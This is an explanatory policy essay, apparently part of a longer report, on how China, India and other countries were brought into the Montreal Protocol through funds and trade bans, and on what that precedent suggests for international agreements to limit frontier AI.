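| May 1989 | Proposes a fund in Helsinki | Sends only its ambassador in Finland, as an observer |
| 29 June 1990 | Delegate promises to recommend ratification | Delegate promises to recommend signature |
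| 18 March 1991 | | Accedes to the Vienna Convention |
| 14 June 1991 | Accedes to the Protocol | |
| 12 September 1991 | Becomes a party | |
| 19 June 1992 | | Accedes to the Protocol |
| 17 September 1992 | | Becomes a party |

In March 1989, Britain hosted a conference in London to win over countries outside the treaty. This was separate from the meeting of the parties there in June 1990. Rajan (1994) reports in *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues* that India's environment minister, Z. A. Ansari, called the treaty's promises of technical help "delightfully vague" and argued that the polluters should pay. China went further and wanted the technology free of charge. Its environment commissioner, Liu Ming-Pu, said China would stay out unless it received support, according to Talbot.

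Accounts differ on where China proposed a fund. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, says China proposed it at the London conference. Zhao and Ortolano, citing a book by China's environment agency, say China proposed it at the first meeting of the parties, in Helsinki two months later. Both could be right if China raised the idea in London and submitted a text in Helsinki.

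According to UNEP's report of the June 1990 meeting, India's delegate said at the end that the original Protocol had discriminated against developing countries and that the amended text met many of their concerns. She said she would recommend it to her government for signature. China's delegate spoke of useful progress and said he would recommend ratification. Neither statement committed a government to anything, and India could not have signed anyway because the period for signature had ended in 1988.

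Pfluger nevertheless says that China signed in June 1990 and India the day after, probably because an earlier writer mistook these promises for signatures. According to the depositary's dates, which the Dutch Treaty Database lists, China acceded one year later and India two years later. The error hides the gap between the two accessions, which is some of the best evidence about what each country wanted.

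### The argument inside the Chinese government

China began following the ozone talks before the Montreal Protocol was agreed. Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, started studying ozone depletion and China's possible contribution to it in 1984. Her research caught the attention of Song Jian, head of the State Science and Technology Commission, who sent observers to a negotiating session in Rome in May 1986. Zhao and Ortolano credit scientists with a major part in persuading China's leaders that the ozone layer needed protection.

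China's ministries disagreed about whether to join. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would ruin its CFC plants, most of which were new. The State Planning Commission thought China had neither the money nor the technology to replace the chemicals. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the refrigerator makers, wanted to join because members of the Protocol would otherwise stop buying Chinese refrigerators.

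In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, told the environment agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits. Trade dominated the discussion. The ministries finally agreed that China would stay out until the treaty guaranteed aid, and would join the negotiations to get that guarantee.

This is unusually direct evidence that the trade ban influenced a government, because a ministry relied on the ban in an internal argument, where it had less reason to posture than diplomats did. The threat gave one ministry a reason to join, but it was not enough to win the argument, and the ministries that would bear the costs held out for compensation.

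China was also more exposed to the ban as a buyer than the size of its own industry suggests. Zhao and Ortolano report that imports supplied 40 per cent of its CFC consumption in 1991. The London Amendment extended the export ban to all members, so a country outside the Protocol could expect to lose most foreign suppliers from 1993. India, the obvious alternative, had only about 8,000 tonnes a year of spare capacity. The shortage would probably have been temporary, since China was building plants quickly and imports fell to 5 per cent of consumption by 1997, but it would have come during a boom in refrigerator production.

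Two other motives are harder to weigh. Several ministries wanted to run China's ozone work, and the environment agency saw the role as a way to gain authority over other international agreements. The prospect of managing funded projects later gave the agency a stronger reason to favour joining, but it was too weak to overrule the planners. China's leaders also wanted other governments to see the country as responsible and cooperative. They already wanted this in 1988, when the American cable appealed to that wish, so it cannot explain why China waited until 1991 to join.

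Practical preparation is enough to explain the year between the London meeting and China's accession. According to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991), China's delegate told the next meeting that the government had used the time to set up technical bodies and complete the legal formalities. With help from UN experts, it had also studied how to phase out the chemicals and drawn up a three-year plan.

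### India's reluctance

India had followed the issue much less closely. It made less than half a per cent of the world's CFCs, and it skipped the Vienna conference of 1985 partly to save foreign currency. Its observer in Montreal had no power to negotiate, and Rajan writes that the restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty took the government by surprise. The government then took more than a year to settle on a policy.

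Indian scientists did not push for action the way Tang had in China. A. P. Mitra, the government's chief scientific adviser on ozone, said in February 1989 that controls in India would have only "moral and promotional value", because the country used so little of the chemicals. Some officials and scientists dismissed skin cancer as a white people's problem. A former consultant to the environment ministry told Rajan that several scientists were worried, but their seniors played down the danger to avoid a public scare.

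Indian industry had more to lose. India made about 7,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989 and could have made 15,000. About four-fifths of the CFCs went into refrigeration and air conditioning, and India had begun exporting refrigerators to the Soviet Union and the Middle East. The Republic of Korea was also interested in buying India's surplus CFCs.

Pfluger writes that two-thirds of the other users were small or informal businesses scattered across the country, and that the government did not know how to find them, let alone convert them. Many barely made a profit, so a ban on their raw material threatened their survival, and help from a fund in Montreal seemed remote. The environment ministry expected a phase-out to be costly and unpopular, and most of the public had no strong opinion about the ozone layer.

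Those who had opinions mostly objected on grounds of fairness and sovereignty. Rich countries had used most of the CFCs, and their companies would now sell the replacements. Indian critics called this "green imperialism". They feared that India would exchange a chemical it could make for one it had to buy, at a price set by a few foreign firms.

Pfluger, who compares the two countries, writes that India had little export trade in these products and no wish for prestige. Rajan, however, found that the government was worried about its image abroad and that the industry had promising exports. Rajan is the better guide to the government's thinking because he interviewed the officials who handled the negotiations, while Pfluger worked from other scholars' accounts.

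### How India bargained

After the Helsinki meeting, India's ambassador there, K. P. Fabian, warned his government that momentum for a phase-out was building and that developing countries would lose out unless somebody organised them. The environment ministry took his advice. In June 1989 it met CFC makers and users and put the price of joining at $2 billion, with $1.2 billion for new plants and substitutes and $800 million for running those plants for ten years.

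At talks in Nairobi that August and September, India asked for developing countries to face no limits on CFC consumption, with a review by 1999. Other developing countries would not support this, given the scientific evidence.

India did better with a complaint about the export ban, which in the 1987 text bound only developing countries. India objected on principle, but it also had a surplus to sell. It asked the parties either to lift the ban on developing countries or to apply it to everyone, and they chose to apply it to everyone. This gave India the equal treatment it wanted, but India had also helped to cut off supplies to countries outside the protocol, including itself, since it had not yet joined.

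In April 1990 India hosted a conference of eighteen developing countries in New Delhi, and its environment ministry proposed that India and China consult each other before either decided to join. China agreed. Separately, news that an Indian firm had won a contract to build a CFC plant in Iraq alarmed European negotiators, who took it as a show of strength. Rajan reports that the Indian delegates had not known about the contract, which other ministries had approved.

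Technology was the last dispute settled in London. India's new environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said she would not sign an agreement that destroyed the country's manufacturing base and forced it to import substitutes. She got the clause recognizing that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on the help they received, but no guarantee that any company would share its technology. India later joined on those terms, so the guarantee cannot have been essential.

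### The extra year

Gandhi told an Indian newspaper soon after the meeting that the developed countries had accepted all of India's conditions. But in August 1990 she told the Rajya Sabha (1990), the upper house of parliament, that the government was still considering its position. She expected joining to cost the government nothing, because the international fund would pay for the change. In another answer in the Rajya Sabha, the government denied that the fund had earmarked any sum for India, although Talbot reports an allocation of $40 million.

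According to Hansard (1991), the British government understood by October 1991 that India would join once enough countries had ratified the London Amendment to bring it into force. The timing of India's accession closely fits this. The amendment needed twenty ratifications and had only two in June 1991. It entered into force on 10 August 1992, after a required 90-day wait, so the twentieth ratification must have come around 12 May. India acceded 38 days later.

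India had a good reason to wait. Until the amendment was in force, the fund rested on a temporary decision, and the clause linking compliance to aid had no legal effect. A country that joined early would accept the treaty's limits and trust the donors to do what they had promised. China took that risk. One of its ministries was pressing for access to export markets, its environment agency was eager to begin, and the ten-year delay meant that little could go wrong in the first few years.

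There are also more ordinary explanations for the timing, though neither explains why the British had heard about the condition months earlier. India changed government twice between the London meeting and the end of June 1991, which may have delayed a decision. The Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments signed treaties on climate and biodiversity, ended five days before India acceded, so officials may have been completing outstanding environmental work.

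By delaying, India left available money unused for more than a year, which also suggests that ready cash mattered less to it than a binding promise. The interim fund was already paying for projects in 1991. According to Hansard, Britain had spent £176,000 on the second phase of a study of how India could phase out CFCs, and it offered to help carry out the findings once India joined.

### Would they have joined without each tool?

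In London the parties changed the terms on money, technology, exports and voting all at once, but left the 1987 import ban and ten-year delay unchanged. Evidence about the ozone layer had also become much stronger since 1987.

China would almost certainly not have joined in 1991 without the fund. Its ministries had agreed among themselves to stay out until aid was guaranteed, and they kept to that position in public for two years. It is less clear that China would have stayed out permanently, because its refrigerator makers would have lost more customers as the membership grew, and the planners might eventually have agreed to join.

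Gandhi, India's minister, said after the London meeting that India could not have held out for long, and that "some years later we could have been forced to sign it without any concessions". She was defending the deal to an Indian audience, so she had reason to make the alternative sound bad. But Rajan found that other policymakers had the same expectation, which they attributed to the trade restrictions. On this evidence, the fund brought India in sooner and on better terms, but India might well have joined without it.

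Without the trade ban, the Ministry of Light Industry would have lacked its main argument for joining, and nobody powerful in Beijing would have had much to gain, since the fund covered only the extra costs of the phase-out. China might still have joined for its standing or for the new technology, but probably later. Few people in India wanted a phase-out for its own sake, so without the ban its government would also have had no strong reason to upset thousands of small firms.

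**Later deadlines.** Madhava Sarma, who led many of India's delegations, told Rajan that developing countries would accept any timetable as long as they had a ten-year delay and somebody else paid the extra costs. So they took little part in the argument over dates. This suggests that China and India needed the delay, even though it had not been enough by itself to persuade them to join.

The problem got easier between 1987 and 1990, as the science firmed up and substitutes came closer to market. In March 1989 Ansari acknowledged that India would not escape if the ozone layer failed, but he said so within days of rejecting the Protocol. Better science made it embarrassing to refuse forever. It also strengthened India's and China's bargaining positions, because other countries became more anxious for them to join.

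Pfluger concludes that the payments, backed by the threat of sanctions, outweighed everything else. By his account, China and India differed in their political systems, scientists' advice, environment agencies and industries, yet both joined after the same changes to the treaty, so those changes explain their decisions better than domestic factors do. This reasoning has some force, but the two cases were not independent. The governments had agreed to consult each other before joining, and each could expect a worse deal if the other settled first.

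Case studies like these can show that a tool was not enough, as with the import ban and the delay. They can also show who used which argument, as in the Chinese ministries. They are much worse at separating the effect of a fund from that of a stricter export ban when negotiators agreed on both the same day. Looking at countries that wanted different things from the treaty helps with that.

### South Korea, Brazil and Indonesia

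The Republic of Korea acceded on 27 February 1992, between China and India. It is the clearest case of the trade ban leading a country to join, since it has not asked for money from the fund and it sold refrigerators and cars all over the world. The agenda of the June 1991 Nairobi meeting included a list of products containing CFCs that members would have to stop buying from non-members. Korea's delegation told the meeting that its government had passed laws to control the chemicals, despite heavy investment in making them and a fear of unemployment and social unrest. The delegation also asked for finance and technology, but Korea joined eight months later without waiting to receive any.

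Brazil joined earlier, on 19 March 1990, when there was still no fund. It may have expected one, because two weeks before, a working group in Geneva had agreed that a fund should cover developing countries' agreed extra costs. Brazil had been among the countries pressing for changes since the previous November, and Talbot notes that it had already begun to phase out CFCs. Joining before the London meeting also gave it a vote there, and it left with a seat on the fund's first Executive Committee. Brazil may have judged that it could get more by helping to write the rules than by holding out. Joining early was less attractive to China and India because the other countries badly wanted them to join.

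Indonesia signed the Protocol in July 1988 but ratified it only on 26 June 1992, a week after India acceded. Its signature shows that it supported the treaty before anyone had offered money, but that support was not enough to make it a member for another four years. The delay is consistent with either a government waiting for the London Amendment, as India's was, or a slow legislature.

### What happened after they joined

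CFC use did not fall in either country for several years after it joined. India's consumption of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 10,300 tonnes in 1991 to about 17,000 in 1995, according to the India Environment Portal's *Measure for measure*. By 1997 China accounted for 34 per cent of world production and 30 per cent of consumption, partly because developed countries had stopped. The Protocol allowed all of this before the freeze of July 1999.

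India's funding grew as the limits approached. T. R. Baalu, India's environment minister from 1999 to 2003, told Parliament that the fund had approved 352 Indian projects worth $132.6 million. The projects were to eliminate 12,800 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage they do, at about $10,400 a tonne. The total was more than three times the allocation that Talbot reports for India in 1990, but only about a fifteenth of the $2 billion India had asked for in 1989.

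Both countries then phased out CFC production before the January 2010 deadline. In July 2007 China closed five of its six remaining CFC plants and kept one to supply makers of asthma inhalers. India stopped production in August 2008, with a similar exception.

In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that somebody was apparently making CFC-11 again. The amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected. The team calculated that world emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production.

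The Environmental Investigation Agency contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby and Sunyoung Park traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded pulses of CFC-11 when the wind blew from China. By running weather models backwards, the team estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, give or take 3,000. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's increase explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and the rest may have come from places too far from any station to detect.

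Zhao and Ortolano had found more than a thousand small firms in the foam industry that received nothing from the fund. Small, scattered users, which India's government had worried about in 1990, turned out to be a serious weakness in China as well. There is no good evidence that the Chinese government approved of the production, but the government had promised to prevent it, and its reporting system did not reveal it.

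China's authorities began inspecting foam makers in 2018 and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below their level before the increase, and world emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes in one year. The other parties did not restrict trade with China. Park and colleagues estimated in 2021 that foam and other products in eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before the illegal production began. This extra CFC-11 will leak into the air over the coming decades.

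## What accession dates and statistical studies show

China and India left a long record of why they joined the Protocol. For most other members, almost the only evidence is the date when each government joined by depositing a document with the UN. Those dates cover every party, so they can at least show whether membership grew when each explanation predicts.

### Deposits by year

The Dutch Treaty Database lists 200 deposits. The last column of the table gives each year's deposits as a percentage of those still to come at the start of that year. This shows the pace better than the raw count because fewer countries were left to join each year.

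| Year | Deposits | Running total | Share of those still to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 30 | 30 | 15% |
| 1989 | 22 | 52 | 13% |
| 1990 | 14 | 66 | 9% |
| 1991 | 9 | 75 | 7% |
| 1992 | 23 | 98 | 18% |
| 1993 | 34 | 132 | 33% |
| 1994 | 15 | 147 | 22% |
| 1995–2019 | 53 | 200 | – |

The total is two more than today's 198 parties because it includes Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, which no longer exist. Five of the 57 deposits in 1992 and 1993 came from states that had broken away from them: Slovenia, Croatia, Slovakia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the Czech Republic. These states took over an existing membership, so only 52 of the 57 deposits were new memberships. East Germany also joined early but is missing from today's list because it ceased to exist in 1990. Counting it gives 59 parties at the end of June 1990, which fits Tolba's round figure of 60.

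Some governments hurried to join before the Protocol's planned entry into force on 1 January 1989. Fourteen of the 30 deposits in 1988 came in December, and the European Community and seven of its members deposited theirs on a single day.

Of the 22 countries that joined in 1989, 17 were developing countries. At that time, the Multilateral Fund did not exist and the ban on imports from countries outside the protocol had not begun. In the eighteen months after the parties agreed on the fund in June 1990, only 17 countries joined, fewer than in 1989 alone, even though the fund started paying for projects in 1991. One possible reason for the slowdown is that the most willing countries had already joined.

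### What the peak of 1992 and 1993 fits

Twenty-six countries joined between October 1992 and March 1993, none of them a successor state. Dominica, Grenada, Jamaica, Lebanon and Peru all deposited their documents on 31 March 1993, which suggests a shared deadline or coordinated effort.

Six countries joined in the six months after the import ban began in January 1990, and 23 joined in the six months after the export ban began in January 1993. The export ban is an obvious candidate to explain the larger number, since it threatened small importers more than the import ban had. Barrett's account of trade pressure would predict a difference like this.

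The exact dates fit less well. Because membership starts 90 days after the deposit, a country that wanted to be a party on 1 January 1993 had to make its deposit by 3 October 1992. Of the 26 countries, only El Salvador did. The others may have reacted when their suppliers began refusing orders, expected some leniency once they had started the process, or joined for a different reason.

Money may also explain why countries joined when they did. The London Amendment entered into force in August 1992, and around the end of that year the parties replaced the interim fund with a permanent one. Other countries may have waited, as India seems to have done, until the amendment had enough ratifications to enter into force, around 12 May. Only the Republic of Korea had joined that year before then, but Cyprus, Guinea, India, Indonesia and Israel all joined in the next seven weeks. Governments that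 joined later could have made the same decision but taken longer over the paperwork. Grants can't explain every case, because Monaco, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia joined during the busiest six months and didn't need help to pay for new refrigerants.

Other things were also changing at the time. China and India had joined, so countries outside the protocol had fewer places to buy CFCs, and there were fewer of them. The Earth Summit of June 1992 had brought environmental treaties to the attention of many cabinets. The break-up of the Soviet Union had created countries that could not have joined earlier, such as Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, which both acceded in 1993.

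All these changes came within about a year and affected most of the countries that had not yet joined. Any one of them, or several together, could have produced the peak. To separate their effects, a researcher needs countries that faced one change but not another. More precise dates wouldn't be enough.

The date of a deposit is also only a rough guide to when a government decided to ratify. Cazals and Sauquet (2013), in *When does cooperation win and why?*, studied how 98 countries ratified 48 global environmental agreements between 1976 and 1999, using exact ratification and election dates. They expected leaders in rich countries to delay costly treaties until after an election, and leaders in developing countries to ratify before one if the treaty might bring in aid. They found that the electoral calendar had a substantial effect on ratification. If an election can shift a deposit by several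 months, the date alone can't show whether a government was responding to the London Amendment or to the export ban, which were only five months apart.

### Testing whether countries influenced each other

Economists have also studied whether one country's decision to join changed the decisions of others. Free riding would make countries less eager to join as membership grew, while Barrett's trade pressure would make them more eager.

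Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, tested for this kind of influence with a correlated probit model. A probit model predicts a yes-or-no choice, here whether a country ratified the Protocol. It gives each country a score based on its characteristics, adds a random term for everything the researcher cannot observe, and predicts ratification if the result is above zero. An ordinary probit treats each country's choice as separate, while a correlated one allows the choices to depend on each other. A simplified version looks like this:

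score = own reasons + λ × (share of other countries inside) + random term

Free riding makes λ negative and trade pressure makes it positive. Suppose a country's own reasons are worth −0.5, λ is 1, and the random term follows the standard bell curve. When the share of countries inside rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the probability that this country joins rises from 38 to 62 per cent. If its own reasons are worth +0.5 and λ is −1, the probability falls from 62 to 38 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

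Beron and colleagues rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying. They also found no sign that other countries' choices influenced a government's decision, according to Cazals and Sauquet.

The rejection of free riding fits most explanations for the Protocol's growth. A trade ban and a fund are both meant to overcome free riding, and if the problem was easy, there was little free riding to overcome. The lack of influence between countries is harder to reconcile with Barrett's tipping point, and fits better with the view that governments joined for their own reasons. In earlier work with Todd Sandler, James Murdoch, one of the three authors, had argued that the early CFC cuts looked like countries acting alone.

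But failing to find an effect does not prove there was none. The trade ban's pressure may have come from the few large producers that joined in 1988, with later accessions by small countries adding little. A yes-or-no outcome also leaves out how long each country took to ratify. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on why countries ratify environmental treaties, explains that most researchers now use survival analysis for this reason. This method estimates the time a country takes to ratify and can include countries that have not yet done so.

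### Reading influence from the dates

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, analyzed the dates when countries joined, treating a treaty as a game in which each government still outside decides in every period whether to join. In the model, membership becomes more valuable over time, so countries eventually join, and the spacing of their dates gives evidence about whether their decisions affect each other.

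Suppose the yearly gain from membership grows by 1 each year for two countries, reaching zero in year 3 for the first and in year 5 for the second.

- If neither cares what the other does, they join two years apart.
- If membership is worth 2 more to each once the other is inside, the first country's accession brings the second forward, and both join in year 3.
- If membership is worth 2 less once the other is inside, because of free riding, the second country waits until year 7.

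Closely spaced dates therefore suggest that each country that joins encourages others to join, while widely spaced dates suggest that it discourages them. Wagner applied the model to the Montreal Protocol, Europe's preferential trade agreements and Germany's bilateral investment treaties, then used simulations to explore what could make governments' decisions depend on each other. Bellelli and colleagues note that models like Wagner's, in which countries can join at different times, predict more cooperation than models in which all countries decide once.

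A sudden change in a treaty's terms can also cause bunching. Suppose the two countries ignore each other, but in year 3 the members impose a trade ban that lowers each one's payoff from staying outside by 2. Both join in year 3, just as they would if the first had drawn in the second. In a model where the benefits of membership rise steadily, such a change could look like influence between countries. This is a serious risk in studies of the Protocol, whose terms changed abruptly in 1992 and 1993.

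Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, extended this approach to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. In their model, countries differ from each other, can leave as well as join, and are unsure how much they will gain when others ratify. In their simulations, measures that make each accession more attractive to the next country can bring full membership sooner, and they estimate the resulting welfare gain. This result supports the logic of Barrett's design, but the study covers many treaties and does not isolate the effect of the Protocol's own trade ban. The possibility of leaving hardly matters for the Protocol, because no party has ever withdrawn.

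Other researchers have found influence between countries where Beron and colleagues did not. Cazals and Sauquet summarise three such results:

- Under the Helsinki Protocol, an agreement on air pollution, polluting neighbours encouraged a country to ratify.
- Across 255 environmental agreements, a country was more likely to ratify when others in its region had.
- Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country's trade and investment partners had a positive influence.

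These findings do not directly contradict the one on Montreal, since countries may well behave differently under different treaties. Governments followed their trading partners on Kyoto even though it had no ban on trade with outsiders. So even if a later study found the same pattern for the Montreal Protocol, it would not prove that the trade ban had caused it.

### Comparing treaties with and without each tool

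Comparing many treaties avoids some of these problems, because only some treaties have trade restrictions or a fund. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* covers 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. It scores how far each treaty restricts trade, using an index of 28 kinds of rule, such as import bans. Treaties with more restrictions gained more members after they entered into force, and their parties amended them more often.

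One of the study's examples comes close to a direct test. Members of the international convention on Atlantic tuna stopped importing tuna caught by ships registered in certain countries outside it. The ships' owners pressed those countries' governments to join, and Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone did. The general result is less secure, because negotiators may restrict trade mainly in treaties where trade is the problem, such as those on ivory or toxic waste, and those treaties might have attracted more members anyway. The study offers no new evidence on the Montreal Protocol, and it cites Beron and colleagues, who dispute whether trade provisions made the protocol more attractive.

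The evidence for payments is similar. A survey by Bellelli and colleagues cites Spilker and Koubi's study of 220 treaties and 162 countries, which found that countries were more likely to ratify treaties that offered developing countries financial or technical help. Another study in the survey found that a fund had the same effect. The survey also supports part of Barrett's argument about how treaties get started. Among 55 agreements, those that set precise targets and required a minimum number of members before entering into force tended to attract more ratifications.

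Trade restrictions and funding are both associated with wider membership, but this doesn't settle which mattered more for ozone. The Montreal Protocol used both, so it adds to the apparent success of each. The OECD counts the financing mechanism among the Protocol's main innovations in environmental law and describes its use of trade restrictions as novel. Countries may also have joined for reasons unrelated to either. Early studies in the survey found that democracies were more likely to ratify the ozone treaties, as they were with other environmental agreements.

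### What data would separate trade pressure from payments

The best evidence would come from comparing countries that were more and less exposed to the export ban, which bound developed countries only once they had ratified the London Amendment. If trade pressure mattered, a small importer that bought its CFCs from a country that had ratified by January 1993 should have joined sooner than one that could expect a similar grant but bought from a country that had not ratified by then. Testing this would require records of who sold CFCs to whom around 1992 and the date each supplier ratified. The comparison would still understate the effect if importers could easily switch suppliers.

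To test whether payments led countries to join, a study would compare countries with similar trade but different expected grants. Estimates of each country's conversion costs from before it joined would indicate the grant it expected, as long as the government had not inflated them to get more money. Comparing countries above and below the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person would not isolate the effect of payments, because countries below it gained later deadlines as well as access to the fund.

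The Kigali Amendment may eventually make it easier to separate the effect of trade restrictions from that of the fund. The fund is already paying for cuts in HFCs, but the amendment's ban on trade with countries that have not ratified it does not start until 2033. If many of the 22 parties that had not ratified by November 2026 do so shortly before the ban, that will be evidence of trade pressure. However, 22 is a small number, and the fund will also start a new budget in 2033 if it keeps its current three-year cycle.

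## How frontier AI differs from ozone-depleting chemicals

### Who has cited the Protocol, and why

Supporters of international limits on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that governments can agree to give up something useful but dangerous, though few discuss how the treaty attracted its members.

AI researchers took up the economics of such treaties early. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, listed reducing existential risk among the global public goods that the world undersupplies, and turned to Barrett's work for guidance. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) cited the Protocol itself in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They proposed a single international laboratory to develop the most advanced AI and a worldwide ban on such work elsewhere. They presented the switch from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent for steering a dangerous technology towards a safer one. Their plan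 also resembles the Protocol in denying AI chips to non-members and sharing benefits among members, but they leave aside whether governments would accept it.

*The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025) is a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology about what AI policy can learn from ozone. The Center, an American group that campaigns on the harms of technology, explains in *From Ozone to AI* that it wants to counter the belief that the course of technology is inevitable. But it says all of the protocol's 198 members came together in Montreal to sign in 1987. Only 55 states took part in the conference, so this account omits the two decades of recruitment that followed.

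Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, borrows the two-stage approach of the ozone treaties, in which governments first agreed to study the problem and later set limits. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, lists the conditions that made the Protocol possible among the questions researchers still need to answer.

Other proposals rely more on arms control. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti, one of the three people behind MAGIC, now argues by analogy with nuclear weapons for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the UN's nuclear inspectorate and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as models. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and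 Governance* (2025), a report led jointly from Beijing and Cambridge, draws on nuclear safety, climate science, trade and public health.

### The case against the comparison

On the Protocol's 37th anniversary, Tom Dlal praised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. A commenter objected that people wrongly see the treaty as a hopeful sign for climate, AI and biosecurity, when it had solved an exceptionally easy problem, with few factories and simple substitutes. According to another comment, AI is also concentrated, in a handful of laboratories that governments could fairly easily pause for a while.

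The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that most global problems become easier to cooperate on as the damage becomes visible and countries deal with each other repeatedly. In its view, these pressures are absent or too slow for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most human work, and the reward for not cooperating is larger than in any earlier case. If this is right, experience with climate and ozone could even mislead negotiators by encouraging them to buy time.

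Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, credit the Protocol's success to clear science, available alternatives and payments that dealt with unequal costs, and think AI governance could use similar arrangements. But they say AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actor and affects competition more immediately, so governing it may require new institutions.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) cite precedents for each article of their draft treaty, but warn that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a plan, not that the plan will work.

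### Three kinds of AI agreement

How far the ozone comparison holds depends on what an AI agreement is for.

| Purpose | What members would do | Closest ozone counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stop developing AI beyond a set point | The 1987 freeze, with no later cuts |
| Capability limit | Ban systems with particular dangerous abilities and allow the rest | Controls on listed chemicals |
| Reporting and testing | Disclose large projects and let outsiders test them | The Vienna Convention's duties to monitor and share information |

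The draft by Scher and colleagues aims to stop AI development short of superintelligence by capping the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train a model. Finke points out that models under the cap would still improve through better data and algorithms. He also describes the alternative of banning certain abilities directly, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help or carry out advanced cyberattacks.

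*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes something closer to reporting and testing. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause a project if it found the risk unacceptable, so the testing requirement could also limit development.

### Who has to be in the core

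The ozone treaty could begin without China. The developing countries outside it, including China and India, had used less than 7 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the world produced in 1986, so the founding members could cut most of the damage first and recruit future consumers later.

An AI agreement that left China for later would omit one of the two leading countries from the start. Finke, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. Chatham House estimates that the two countries together outspend the rest of the world on AI. It put Chinese investment for 2025 at $98 billion and private American investment at $110 billion. (The American figure leaves out government money, so the true gap is probably wider.)

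The core of an AI agreement could also be much smaller. The Protocol had 30 members when it entered into force, while two governments could cover most frontier development. But either of them could prevent a halt by refusing. Neither could do what the United States did in 1987, when it started with willing partners and later paid reluctant countries to join.

Chatham House thinks the AI race between the United States and China is preventing shared institutions from forming. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a newsletter article on lessons from climate policy, warns against assuming that China will refuse to cooperate. It points out that climate campaigners long saw China as wrecking their efforts, yet the country now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. The warning about prejudice is fair, but China can make money by selling solar panels, while holding back an AI system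 earns it nothing directly.

Reporting and testing duties could start with a smaller core of countries. American allies could agree on common tests without China and still learn something useful about the models their own companies build.

### A concentrated supply chain

AI compares well with CFCs in how few companies control production. Fewer than six companies dominated CFC production, but countries such as India could build their own plants. According to Miotti, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Most of the leading designs come from the American company Nvidia. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than a hundred actors worldwide, and probably about thirty, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model.

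A small group of governments has more control over the supply of AI chips than the early parties to the Protocol had over ozone-depleting chemicals. But chips don't get used up as refrigerants do. A country that lost access to CFCs soon had trouble refilling its refrigerators, while a country that stockpiled chips before an agreement could use them for years. Once somebody has trained a model, others can copy it almost for free.

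AI companies may also want rules that bind their foreign competitors, as DuPont did. They already face different rules in different places. Scholefield and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while President Biden's 2023 order, since withdrawn, set its reporting threshold ten times higher. A single international rule could be cheaper to follow and would restrict competitors equally.

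Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Such statements are easy to make. DuPont expected to sell the replacement for CFCs at several times their price, whereas an AI company that accepts a halt has no obvious new product to sell.

### What could replace a forgone AI system

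An HFC refrigerator keeps food cold just as a CFC one does, so the owner gives up almost nothing by switching. Hausenloy and colleagues hope for a similar switch in AI, to systems designed from the start to have known limits. They also cite unleaded petrol, which at first competed poorly with leaded petrol but later overtook it.

They admit that they have little evidence that such designs would work, and that safer systems would probably be less capable, a loss they call a "safety tax". Research on these designs could also backfire. If the laboratory found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, somebody else could apply the method to the largest models and make them more powerful.

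Narrow AI systems are a partial substitute for general ones. A country that gave up general systems could still use AI for medical imaging, fraud detection or predicting the shapes of proteins, and for many users this might be enough. Narrow systems would not satisfy a government or company that wants a system that could do most kinds of work, including research and military planning.

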